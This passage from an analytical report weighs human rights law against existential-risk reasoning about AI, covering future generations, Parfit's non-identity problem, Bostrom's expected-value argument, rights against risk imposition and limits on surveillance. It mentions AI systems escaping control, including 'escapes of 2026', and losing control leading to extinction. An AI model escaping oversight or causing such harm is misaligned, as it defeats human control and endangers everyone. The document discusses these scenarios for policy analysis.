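The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further than the German judges in its advisory opinion OC-32/25, *The Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (29 May 2025). The court recognised a right to a healthy climate, which protects both present and future generations, according to I-CONnect's *When Climate Reached the Inter-American Court of Human Rights*. It also described the climate emergency as an existential threat to the future of humankind, as Verfassungsblog (2025) reports, and held that no state may opt out of the ban on irreversibly damaging the ecosystems that life depends on.

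In this opinion, a human rights court reasoned about the survival of the species, as a claim about extinction by AI would need to. But the opinion concerns the climate, and advisory opinions don't bind states as judgments do, although the court expects national authorities in its member states to take them into account. Two months later, the International Court of Justice also endorsed the idea of a responsibility to pass on the conditions for a dignified life to people who don't yet exist, as Opinio Juris' *Not Only Humans, Not Only the Present* (2025) notes.

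| Text | What it offers people not yet born | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| General Comment 36 (2018) | Recognition that environmental damage threatens their right to life | Authoritative, not binding |
| *Neubauer* (2021) | A duty on the state, but no rights of their own | Binding in Germany |
| Maastricht Principles (2023) | Every human right | None, except where they restate existing law |
| UN Declaration (2024) | A pledge about their needs and interests | Not binding |
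| OC-32/25 (2025) | A share in the right to a healthy climate | Advisory |

### The non-identity problem

Even if states accepted all the Maastricht Principles, a philosophical difficulty called the non-identity problem would remain. The British philosopher Derek Parfit set it out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Risking Future Generations* (Kumar 2018) opens with one of Parfit's examples, a choice between two energy policies.

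Both policies are safe for at least three centuries. The riskier one gives people a higher standard of living, but involves burying nuclear waste where an earthquake might release it in the distant future. The country chooses the riskier policy. Centuries later an earthquake releases the waste, and the radiation gives thousands of people an incurable disease that kills them at about 40. Suppose one of them is a woman called Ana.

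Ana looks like an obvious victim of the policy. The argument that she isn't goes like this:

1. Ana grew from one particular egg and one particular sperm. If her parents had conceived a child a month later, they would have had somebody else.
2. An energy policy affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After a few centuries, a different policy would have produced an entirely different population. Parfit asked how many of his readers would have been born if nobody had invented railways or cars.
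3. Under the safe policy, therefore, Ana would never have existed.
4. Ana's life is short, but it is worth living.
5. To harm someone is to make them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
6. The risky policy therefore didn't harm Ana, or anyone else whom the radiation killed.

Parfit still thought the country had chosen badly. He concluded that the objection couldn't be that the choice was worse for anybody, and he spent years looking for a better objection. The same puzzle arises for someone born a century into an AI-enabled dictatorship, because without the coup her grandparents might never have met. For the same reason, the people who will be born whatever we do include babies already on the way, but hardly anyone who will be alive in 2150.

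Human rights lawyers usually reply that rights belong to whoever comes to exist. Herrler (2022), in *Human rights and climate risks for future generations*, argues that this requires only three assumptions: people with human rights will live on Earth in the future, actions today can affect those rights, and future people will still need things like food, clean water and somewhere safe to live. It doesn't matter who those people are. Ana has a right to life, and the country violated it by exposing her to lethal radiation, even though it made its decision long before she was born.

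The philosopher Derek Bell, whom Herrler quotes, points out that every duty based on human rights has to come before the harm it is meant to prevent, so there is always a gap between them, and its length makes no difference in principle. If a builder builds a school badly and it collapses ten years later, he has wronged the six-year-olds inside, even though none of them had been born when he built it. Basson, Liebenberg and colleagues (2025), drafters of the Maastricht Principles, reason similarly in *Commentary to the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations*. They adopt the example of the residents of Mumbai at the end of 2180. Nobody can name these people, but we can foresee what would deny them their basic rights.

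Parfit anticipated this reply and pointed out that Ana might be glad the country took the risk, since she owes her life to it. If she would happily waive her right, it is hard to see what her complaint is. But we don't normally excuse a wrong because the victim owes her existence to it. A woman born into slavery would probably never have existed without it, and no court today would accept that as a defence. Kumar also argues that a government can wrong people by putting their interests at risk without a good enough justification, which doesn't require showing that they would have been better off otherwise.

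Some philosophers change the definition of harm in step 5 instead. On a threshold account, a policy harms someone if it leaves her below a minimum standard, whatever would have happened otherwise. This suits human rights law, which consists largely of minimum standards. A court hearing a torture case, for example, doesn't ask whether the victim would have existed under a different government.

A threshold account also has drawbacks. It ignores losses above the threshold, so a policy that made everyone in 2200 half as rich as they could have been would count as harming nobody, provided they still had enough. Setting the threshold high doesn't solve the problem, because parents in a poor country might then count as harming their children just by having them.

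A government can also owe duties to groups. Ana's country existed when its government chose the policy and still exists when the earthquake comes, so it is worse off than it would have been without the policy. The Maastricht Principles include "groups and peoples" among future generations for this kind of reason. But a duty to the country doesn't explain what the government did to Ana, and the Human Rights Committee doesn't hear complaints about the rights of peoples.

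The reply that rights belong to whoever comes to exist is probably good enough for a lawyer. It requires no theory of identity, and it matches how courts already treat delayed harm. The rulings in the climate cases didn't depend on the non-identity problem. The problem is useful here mainly for showing the assumptions behind each reply.

### If nobody is born

Most of these replies depend on Ana being alive to have a right or to fall below a threshold. If an AI system kills everyone in 2050, Ana won't exist. The people who might have lived in 2180 won't suffer, die early or lack clean water, because they won't exist either.

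Herrler acknowledges that existential risks might challenge the assumption that people with human rights will live on Earth in the future. He answers that such risks threaten the conditions future people need to exercise their rights, not their status as rights-holders. This is true if people survive on a ruined planet, but not if humanity goes extinct. The Maastricht definition has the same limitation, because it covers generations that "do not yet exist but will exist". If humanity died out in 2050, the definition would never have covered the people who would otherwise have been born later.

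No human rights treaty gives possible people a right to exist, which would be the obvious way to close this gap. If they had such a right, any couple who used contraception would violate it, the state would have a duty to protect possible people from such couples, and the number of rights-holders would have no limit. The right would also conflict with the UN convention on discrimination against women, which protects the right to decide freely on the number and spacing of one's children. Even the American Convention on Human Rights, which protects life "in general, from the moment of conception", applies only once somebody has been conceived. Possible people therefore have no right to exist, and failing to create them does not violate their rights.

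Suppose one AI disaster kills everybody, and another leaves 10,000 survivors whose descendants live in misery for centuries. The second disaster violates the rights of each new generation, whereas extinction violates only the rights of those alive at the time. Counting violations could therefore make extinction seem the lesser harm. Human rights law doesn't require this counting, but it offers no way to explain why extinction is worse.

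Duties to groups are easier to defend, because humanity exists now and someone could destroy it. The law already treats the destruction of a group as something more than the killing of its members. In 1946 the UN General Assembly called genocide "a denial of the right of existence of entire human groups". But the 1948 Genocide Convention protects only national, ethnic, racial and religious groups, and requires an intent to destroy them. A developer who lost control of an AI system would have no such intent. Nor does any treaty give humanity as a whole a right to survive.

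### What is wrong with extinction

If possible people have no rights, an explanation of why it would be wrong to cause extinction has to start from people who exist. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns offers one in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), using T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. On this moral theory, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Anyone who rejects a principle must point to what it would do to a particular person, so an objection that the world would contain less of something valuable doesn't count. Similarly, a human rights complainant has to show what the state did to her.

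Finneron-Burns considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong, and accepts two of them.

| What extinction would do | Accepted as a reason? | Rights that might cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent millions of people from being born | No | None |
| End rational life and civilisation | No | Cultural rights, but only for people who are alive |
| Cause existing people pain or death | Yes | Life; freedom from cruel treatment |
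| Cause psychological trauma | Yes | Health; possibly private life |

A possible person can't reject a principle that allows extinction, because if people followed it, that person would never exist to object. The end of civilisation doesn't count on its own either, because once everyone is dead it burdens nobody. But people who knew the end was coming might feel dread, or lose their sense of purpose because no one would be left to continue their work, and this distress counts because it happens to them.

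Under Finneron-Burns's theory, how humanity dies out therefore matters a great deal. An AI system that killed everyone painlessly in their sleep would still take the rest of each person's life, so everyone would have an objection. Extinction would not be wrong under the theory if people gradually and freely stopped having children and nobody minded.

Many philosophers think this leaves out most of what would be lost through extinction. *'Humanity'*, a later paper by Finneron-Burns, discusses several of their views. Parfit described people who care most about science, art and moral progress, and believe the greatest achievements in these fields lie centuries ahead. Johann Frick argues that humanity has "final value", meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that this gives us a reason to ensure that it survives in a flourishing state. These are serious reasons to prevent extinction, but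 they would be hard to express as human rights because no person can claim the loss as theirs.

The later paper also describes ways humanity might end without anybody dying. In one example, a virus removes people's ability to reason. In a variation, they become so dependent on technology that they lose their intelligence. Human rights law applies more readily to this outcome than to extinction, because the people would be alive and would keep all their rights, including the right to education. They might be unable to use those rights, but someone could at least identify the people the state had failed.

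In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) object that Finneron-Burns and Frick dismiss possible people too quickly. They think contractualism could give weight to such people, and draw on a suggestion from Parfit's late work that existence can be good for a person even if it isn't better for them than never existing. A possible person's claim could also be weaker than a living person's, which would avoid the conclusion that couples must have as many children as they can.

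Their objection may succeed as moral philosophy, and it would help explain why so many people feel that extinction would be worse than the deaths it involved. But it doesn't provide a human right. A claim that any couple can override without giving a reason is too weak to resemble the right to life.

### The case against talking about future generations

Some lawyers think that appeals to people not yet born do damage even when they are sincere. The best-known critic is the legal scholar Stephen Humphreys, who wrote *Against future generations* (2022) about climate change. Politicians discussing climate change often talk about the sacrifices they must make and the legacy they will leave. Humphreys argues that this language blurs important boundaries and lets the people who use it avoid urgent responsibilities to people alive today while appearing to accept responsibility for an abstract future.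 For example, a minister can promise to protect people in 2100 while doing nothing for a family whose house flooded last week.

An AI company could similarly talk about safeguarding the next thousand years while ignoring people who have already lost welfare payments because of a faulty algorithm.

Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, who helped draft the Maastricht Principles, and her colleagues Garg and Agarwalla replied to Humphreys in *In Defence of Future Generations* (2023). They argue that he describes only part of a much broader tradition, and cite indigenous law, environmental rulings and legal practice. They think talk of future generations has "emancipatory power" because it could help reshape international law around justice and solidarity across time. They agree that the discussion should stay close to real experience, and call for more cooperation with the communities on the front line.

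The Maastricht Principles also partly address Humphreys's argument. They require states to remedy violations against people alive today, partly so that these wrongs don't pass to the next generation. When a state restricts an activity for the sake of the future, the restrictions must not disproportionately burden disadvantaged groups. A politician could still quote the Principles selectively and leave these parts out, so the Principles don't refute his point about how people use the idea.

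Humphreys published a rejoinder, and others have since added to the criticism. Jones (2025), in *No Future for Future Generations*, argues that international environmental law counts only some humans as future generations. Netto, in *The Struggle Is Now*, is wary of giving future generations rights in the present, and asks whether it makes sense to treat all future people as a single group. Nolan, in *Children and Future Generations Rights before the Courts*, finds that vague definitions have hampered litigation, especially because courts don't clearly separate future generations from children who are already alive. This distinction matters in practice because a ten-year-old, unlike an unborn person, can be a victim under existing treaties.

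Humphreys's criticism is strongest where protecting the future competes with helping people now. Climate policy often involves this choice because the worst effects of today's emissions will come decades later. An AI system that killed everyone would kill people alive today, possibly within a few decades, so the two goals conflict much less. This weakens his objection to worrying about extinction, but it also makes mentioning future generations less necessary.

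### What the rights of living people can justify

If a loss of control led to human extinction in 2045, everyone alive at the time would die, and each of them would have a right to life. That includes the two billion or more children who will probably be born between now and then. Although they don't exist yet, a government that carelessly let the disaster happen would violate their rights as fully as those of people alive today. A rights claim could cover all these deaths and the pain and fear that came before them, but not the loss of the lives that would have begun after 2045 or of everything humanity might have gone on to achieve.

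For most practical purposes, a government's duties to its living population are reason enough to take precautions that also protect future generations. Carey (2022) argues in *Circumventing the Non-identity Problem* that our duties to people alive today already require much the same outcomes as duties to future generations would, so we can often avoid the non-identity problem without solving it. This is especially true of AI, because secure laboratories, independent testing and prompt reports of escapes would protect both groups.

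The two kinds of reasons support different policies when precautions would deprive living people of something important. A patient with an incurable cancer might want AI research to go as fast as possible, because a cure in ten years would come too late for her. If only living people count, her right to life weighs against a long delay, and a government might reasonably accept a slightly higher risk of disaster to save patients like her. Someone who also counts future lives in an expected-value calculation would probably demand far more caution. Human rights law has no way to weigh those future lives, although it also doesn't require a government to move as fast as the patient wants.

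Living people's rights also cover some forms of extinction that wouldn't kill anyone. If an AI system helped spread a virus that made everyone infertile, humanity would die out within about a century. Spreading the virus would violate the right to found a family, which article 23 of the ICCPR protects, and would seriously interfere with people's bodies without their consent. Every adult who wanted children could bring a complaint. But if people stopped having children because they preferred the company of machines, and nobody had deceived or pressured them, humanity could die out without anyone's rights being violated.

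A country that wanted to prevent even that would need a duty that doesn't depend on anyone being able to claim it, rather than a right. Article 20a of the German constitution is a model. It requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life, with responsibility for future generations in mind. It covers the environment and animals, but another country could adopt a similar duty to protect the survival of humanity. Possible people would still be unable to sue, but living people could rely on the duty alongside their own rights, as Neubauer and the other complainants did. The duty could not justify forcing anyone to have children.

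## Human rights compared with existential-risk reasoning

A legal duty to protect humanity's survival would be unusual, but philosophers have argued for decades that there is a moral one. The best-known version of the argument is Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which defines an existential risk as one that threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life", or that would permanently and drastically destroy its potential for a desirable future.

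The second half of the definition covers disasters that people survive, and here it differs sharply from human rights law. Bostrom counts "permanent stagnation" as an existential catastrophe, in which humanity survives but never comes close to the most advanced technology it could achieve. A peaceful, free and contented world that stayed permanently at roughly today's level of technology would qualify, though it might violate nobody's rights. Human rights law grew largely out of the crimes of the Nazi regime, which lasted twelve years. Yet Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* classed a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade as an "endurable" risk rather than an existential one, because humanity could eventually recover. He added that endurable doesn't mean acceptable.

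The definition of existential catastrophe is also not completely clear, according to Greaves (2023), who asks in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, for example, whether it should refer to lost potential or to lost expected value.

### The expected-value argument

You find an expected value by multiplying the size of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If there were a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone, the expected number of deaths among the 8.2 billion people alive would be 82 million, about as many as the Second World War caused on the higher estimates. That figure is an average over two possible outcomes, one in which nobody dies and one in which everybody does.

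Bostrom also counts the people who would otherwise have lived later. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living about a century, there could be 10^16 future lives. A 1 percent chance of losing them is an expected loss of 10^14 (100 trillion) lives, more than a million times the first figure. Bostrom considers 10^16 conservative because it leaves out settling space and minds that run on computers. Including them raises his estimate to 10^52 lives.

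Nick Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least as much as saving 100 million lives. He derives maxipok from this, the rule of thumb that we should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

If the probability of extinction is 1 percent, counting future lives hardly affects the decision, since 82 million expected deaths among people now alive would already justify very expensive precautions. It matters a great deal when the probability is tiny. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction means about eight expected deaths among people now alive, and no government would close an industry over that. Counting 10^16 future lives raises the expected loss to about ten million lives.

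Nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction by AI from a one-in-a-million chance, so the result of the expected-value calculation depends mostly on a guess. Bostrom replies that a risk isn't negligible just because it is hard to quantify, just as a cave is unsafe to enter if you can't tell whether there is a lion inside. That is a good reason to investigate the risk, but it doesn't provide a probability to multiply by 10^16 future lives.

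Bostrom also assumes, for simplicity, that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts equally whether or not the person exists yet. The second assumption is incompatible with human rights law, which gives possible people no rights. Bostrom thinks other moral views support giving existential risk a similar priority. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees humanity's future as a vast shared project to which we owe some loyalty. Someone could therefore take existential risk very seriously without relying on the number 10^16.

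Adding up lives can also favour putting one person at very high risk to spare many people a small one, which human rights lawyers would resist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* describes a choice between exposing one person to a 90 percent chance of death and exposing 100 people to a 1 percent chance each. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1, so minimising them favours the first option. Many people would call that unfair to the one person. The *Osman* test supports this objection, because that person plainly faces a real and immediate risk and the other hundred might not.

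### Parfit's three outcomes

Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. The outcomes below assume today's population and Bostrom's lower estimate of future lives.

| Outcome | Living people killed | Future lives lost |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | None | None |
| War kills 99 percent | 8.118 billion | Perhaps few in the long run, if humanity recovers |
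| War kills everyone | 8.2 billion | 10^16 |

Parfit believed that most people see a greater difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people than between that war and one that kills everyone. He thought the second difference was "very much greater". Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and could last for a very long time, so a war that killed everyone would prevent nearly all of the history it could have had.

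Parfit thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and a war that kills 99 percent of humanity than between that war and one that kills everyone. Human rights law gives the same answer. The first war would deprive 8.118 billion people of their lives, and the second would kill 82 million more. Those additional deaths would be an unprecedented atrocity, but they are about 1 percent of the total.

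Governments face less extreme versions of this choice. Suppose officials have the money to deal with only one of two dangers from AI. They estimate a 10 percent chance of a pandemic that someone designs with a model's help and that kills a billion people, after which civilisation recovers, and a 1 percent chance of a loss of control that kills everyone. The expected deaths among living people are 100 million for the pandemic and 82 million for the loss of control, so an official who counts only the living would start with the pandemic. An official who also counts Bostrom's future lives would strongly favour starting with the loss of control. Human rights law wouldn't dictate either choice, since courts leave such priorities largely to governments. But an official who started with the loss of control would have to explain to the pandemic's likely victims why people who may never exist had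 come first.

### Whether a small risk violates a right

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights is itself a violation. It would be absurd to answer that every risk violates a right, or that risk alone never does. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, points out that anyone who makes toast creates a tiny risk, perhaps one in billions, of a fire that kills a neighbour. If every risk violated a right, nobody could make toast or drive without violating someone's rights. But if risk alone never did, a man could play Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger without violating the stranger's rights, provided the gun didn't fire.

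Courts mostly avoid Nozick's question by asking whether the state took reasonable care. Someone still has to decide how much risk is reasonable, and philosophers have suggested several ways to do so.

The simplest option is a threshold, so that only risks above a certain size violate a right. Smith uses one in 500,000 for the sake of argument. In a hypothetical case, a man has 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, only one of which contains a bullet. He picks one at random, spins the cylinder and fires at the sleeping stranger. The chance of killing her is one in 600,000, which is below the threshold, yet the police should obviously stop him.

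Thresholds also reward spreading a risk over more people. Smith takes an example from the philosopher McCarthy in which a man can dump toxic chemicals in a pond or a river. Using the pond has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming the neighbour who shares it, while using the river has a one-in-a-million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. A threshold between those two figures forbids using the pond and allows using the river, although the chance that somebody downstream will be harmed is nearly two in three.

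*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei putting the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at between 10 and 25 percent. By that estimate, frontier AI development as a whole seems far above any sensible risk threshold, since one round of Russian roulette with a six-chambered revolver carries a risk of about 17 percent. But the estimate covers the whole technology, including its misuse by people and governments, so it doesn't give the risk of one company's decision to train one model. A limit on single training runs could also miss their combined risk. A hundred runs that each carried a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction would together carry a chance of about 1 percent, and each developer could still say that its own run was under the limit. Regulators set numerical limits in industries with long accident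 records, but nobody has such a record for AI that escapes control.

McCarthy would drop the threshold and accept that every risk infringes a right, but allow the infringement when the reasons are good enough. Smith objects that this trivialises rights, since wanting toast would then be enough to override one. Smith would consider normalcy as well as probability. Roughly, a fatal toaster fire needs a special explanation, but a revolver that may be loaded doesn't need one if it fires when someone pulls the trigger. By that standard, the case against careless AI testing is stronger now, because an agent's escape needs much less explanation than before 2026.

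Another way to soften the rule is to allow risks if whoever creates them pays for any harm. Holm, in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016), finds serious practical problems with both thresholds and compensation. Compensation is impossible for extinction. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* suggests that it is wrong to risk more harm than anyone could realistically repair. That would clearly rule out risking extinction, but defenders of such a principle would also have to explain why people may drive, since nobody can repair a death on the road.

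Consent looks more promising, because people may accept risks to themselves that others have no right to impose. But if everyone had to agree, any resident could ban cars from her town, and any one of 8.2 billion people could stop a training run. Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to under fair conditions. For AI, the answer depends on how dangerous and how useful the technology will be, and people disagree about both.

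People exposed to a risk without being asked have a reasonable complaint. In 2018 residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing there. One couple, whose ten-year-old son had narrowly escaped being hit, objected that nobody had asked them whether they wanted to be "part of their beta test". *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) argues that the company wronged such people even if no car ever touched them, because it had unchecked power over their safety and they couldn't avoid the danger or contest it. The paper calls this domination and compares it to living under a kind slave-owner, who doesn't interfere but could at any time.

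This describes most people's position in relation to frontier AI companies quite well. It also suggests a practical remedy. A regulator that can refuse a licence and a court that will hear a challenge could give people some control over a risk without giving each of them a veto. A patient in Nairobi has no such regulator or court when the laboratory is in San Francisco.

Under the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's proposal of fair exchange, everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but society may override it if the exposure is part of a fair system that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another, but they all benefit from being able to drive. Frontier AI could satisfy this test for moderate risks if its benefits reached the people it endangers, for instance through cheaper medicine and compensation funds. Everyone would share the risk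 of extinction equally, but a large part of the profits currently goes to a few companies and their investors.

Fair exchange is probably the best of these answers, and a government could find out whether the exchange is fair. But even a fair system wouldn't make a 10 percent chance of killing everyone acceptable. A cancer patient who can't wait for a cure might accept that risk for herself, but not for her neighbours' children. So the test still needs an upper limit on the risk, which a government would have to set without a reliable estimate of that risk.

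### Limits on what a government may do

If 10^14 expected lives are at stake, the loss of freedom for a few thousand innocent people may look small. Bostrom doesn't say that maxipok overrides everything, and he accepts that there are other moral ends. But the calculation includes no protection for those few thousand people, whereas human rights law protects them and has some rules that allow no exceptions.

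In 2002 a law student, Magnus Gäfgen, kidnapped an 11-year-old boy in Frankfurt. The police believed the boy might still be alive, and an officer threatened to have Gäfgen tortured unless he revealed where the boy was. Gäfgen confessed that he had already killed him. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010) that the threat was inhuman treatment, which the Convention forbids whatever the reason. Police therefore couldn't torture an engineer to find out where copies of an escaped AI system were running.

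In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The judges held that the state would be treating the innocent passengers as mere objects, even if they were about to die anyway. But they left open what the state might do about an attack that aimed to destroy the political community, which is closer to what people fear from AI.

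The rights to privacy, free expression and peaceful assembly are more flexible. A government may restrict them, but the restriction must have a basis in clear, public law (legality) and serve a legitimate aim that milder measures wouldn't achieve (necessity). Its harm to people's rights must also not outweigh its benefit (proportionality).

The government can go further and derogate, which means temporarily suspending some of its obligations. Article 4 of the ICCPR allows this when a public emergency "threatens the life of the nation" and the government has officially proclaimed it. The measures must go no further than the situation strictly requires and must not discriminate on grounds such as race or religion, and the government must notify the other parties to the treaty. It can never suspend the right to life, the bans on torture and slavery, or freedom of thought. The Human Rights Committee's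 General Comment 29 (2001) adds that the measures must be temporary and mainly aim to restore normal conditions.

An AI threat could probably qualify as an emergency before anyone died. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain derogated from the European Convention to detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that there was an emergency even though no such attack had yet taken place in Britain, because a state does not have to "wait for disaster to strike". The Court still ruled against Britain because the detention power applied only to foreigners, although some British citizens posed the same threat.

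A government can therefore act on a danger before its citizens could bring a complaint about it. Although the Dutch residents would fail to show that a training run threatened them imminently, their government could still restrict the run, and could proclaim an emergency if the evidence were strong enough. Human rights law is less of an obstacle to a regulator who wants to prevent a catastrophe than the rules on victim status might suggest.

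### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) tests these limits harder than any existing emergency. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Deterrence wouldn't be enough, because a few people would want to destroy a city even if they were certain to be caught.

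In that world, Bostrom argues, states would need to monitor people closely enough to stop every attempt. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings, and officers can call the wearer or send a drone if something looks suspicious. At about $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 percent of the world's economic output. He also mentions locking up anyone judged, on unreliable indicators, to have more than a 1 percent chance of attempting to destroy a city.

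Bostrom presents this as a thought experiment. He doesn't claim to know that the urn contains a black ball, and he says he offers no judgment on whether more surveillance would be good overall. But he says that if one malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a state that refused such controls because of a constitutional right to privacy would be a "delinquent" member of the international community.

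Applying the legal tests to his two proposals, and to a narrower one for AI, gives quite different results.

| Test | Monitoring everyone | Detaining anyone above 1 percent | Monitoring frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legality | Possible, with a clear law | Doubtful, because people couldn't tell what would get them detained | Possible, with a clear law |
| Necessity | Not met while narrower controls might work | Not met if closer monitoring would be enough | Probably met, given the escapes of 2026 |
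| Proportionality | Almost certainly not met without a specific threat | Not met, since up to 99 in 100 detainees might be innocent | Probably met, if inspectors protect trade secrets and staff privacy |
| Derogation | Perhaps for a short time after an attack | Very unlikely | Not needed |

The detention policy shows the disagreement most clearly. If a plotter would kill a million people, detaining someone with a 1 percent chance of being a plotter saves 10,000 lives in expectation. But a 1 percent chance falls far short of the Human Rights Committee's standard, which allows detention on security grounds only if the state proves that the individual poses a "present, direct and imperative threat" and that there is no alternative to detention.

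The necessity test favours measures that Bostrom also recommends, at least as partial protection. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody needed a DNA synthesis machine at home. Frontier AI suits this approach because training the most capable models takes large data centres, and only a few companies do it. Placing an inspector in each of those companies would interfere with far fewer people than making everyone wear a camera.

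Bostrom would answer that a government might have only hours or days to react to a black ball, too little time to build a surveillance system, so he suggests building one in advance and keeping it on standby. This is a serious argument about timing, but he also concedes that it would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that a later government could switch on for its own purposes. A prime minister who used AI to stay in power would want exactly this system. A permanent dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's own definition, so even someone who cares only about existential risk has a reason to defend privacy. Bostrom hopes that technical safeguards could help, such as requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can use the recordings.

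Human rights law has no good answer to the worst version of his scenario, in which the danger is real and permanent and nothing milder works. The right to privacy isn't absolute, and a state must also protect life, so a court might accept monitoring that it would reject today. It couldn't easily treat the monitoring as a derogation, because a permanent danger leaves no normal conditions to return to. The law would mainly help by making the government prove that the danger is real and permanent and that nothing milder would work, and by keeping those claims under review.

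### Whether talk of extinction is a distraction

Many people who work on human rights think existential-risk reasoning draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers a 2023 editorial in which *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and called such narratives "fearmongering". The same year, two Amnesty International staff members saw a "brutal double irony" in the statement on extinction that more than 350 AI professionals had signed. Some signatories ran the companies building the technology, and those companies already had the power to make it safer. The two writers wanted the companies to start human rights due diligence at once.

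Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected the critics' reasons and set them out as an argument. Talk of extinction is supposed to have four effects:

1. It makes AI look more powerful, which attracts investment.
2. It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they call for self-regulation.
3. It helps companies turn public discussion towards the future, and away from harms they cause now.
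4. It leads politicians to write laws about systems that don't exist yet.

The AI researcher Timnit Gebru sees warnings about existential risk from AI as a diversion by people who have invested heavily in the technology. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch would rather concentrate on known problems such as misinformation, biased data and the loss of privacy.

Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for any of the four effects. They think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment. On lawmaking, they note that California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed the one on catastrophic risks, the opposite of what the critics would predict. They accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased material from training data might greatly reduce present harms but do nothing to prevent extinction. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works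 for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, but readers can check the examples themselves.

Some human rights organisations reject the choice between present and future harms. In *Existential risk or tool for inclusive prosperity?* (2023), the Institute for Human Rights and Business treated uncontrolled AI as a possible existential threat and complained that human rights had not featured prominently in efforts to regulate AI.

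The best direct evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they report three online survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

The researchers divided the participants at random into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about AI as a threat to humanity, one about its immediate harms, and one about its benefits. The fourth read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies,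 they also rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. But they didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Every group in the third study thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

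In the second study, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the larger third study found no such effect. It was probably due to chance, but it makes the evidence slightly less consistent than the paper's title suggests.

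The experiments tested a narrow version of the charge. Participants read a few headlines once, so the results can't show what years of such coverage would do. On the main questions they rated each danger separately and could be very worried about all of them, whereas a parliament has limited time and a foundation has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the findings don't settle how institutions set their agendas and spend their money. It contrasts them with Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. Hoes and Gilardi also collected their data when the danger was easier to dismiss as science fiction, two years before the escapes of 2026.

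Campaigners have a separate reason to talk about present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. Campaigners who want strict controls on frontier AI mainly to prevent extinction might therefore win more support by talking about jobs and children.

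The charge of distraction is most convincing against people who accept Bostrom's whole calculation, because they would see a shift of resources as the right result. He writes that altruism is too scarce to waste on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". A regulator with 100 inspectors who applied maxipok strictly might send all of them to the frontier laboratories and none to check an algorithm that wrongly stops people's welfare payments. Human rights law would allow the regulator to send most of them there, but a family whose payments had stopped would still have a claim, and the government couldn't defeat it by pointing to the 10^16 people who might live later.

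## Human rights impact assessments compared with safety cases

An inspector at a frontier AI laboratory could review a safety case or a human rights impact assessment. A safety case, the document an inspector would review on an oil rig, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A human rights lawyer would more likely ask for an impact assessment, in which a company works out whose rights its system may harm, how severely, and what to do about it. Companies can write both before anything goes wrong, so neither requires a victim. But the two can lead to quite different conclusions about the same AI model.

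### How a safety case is built

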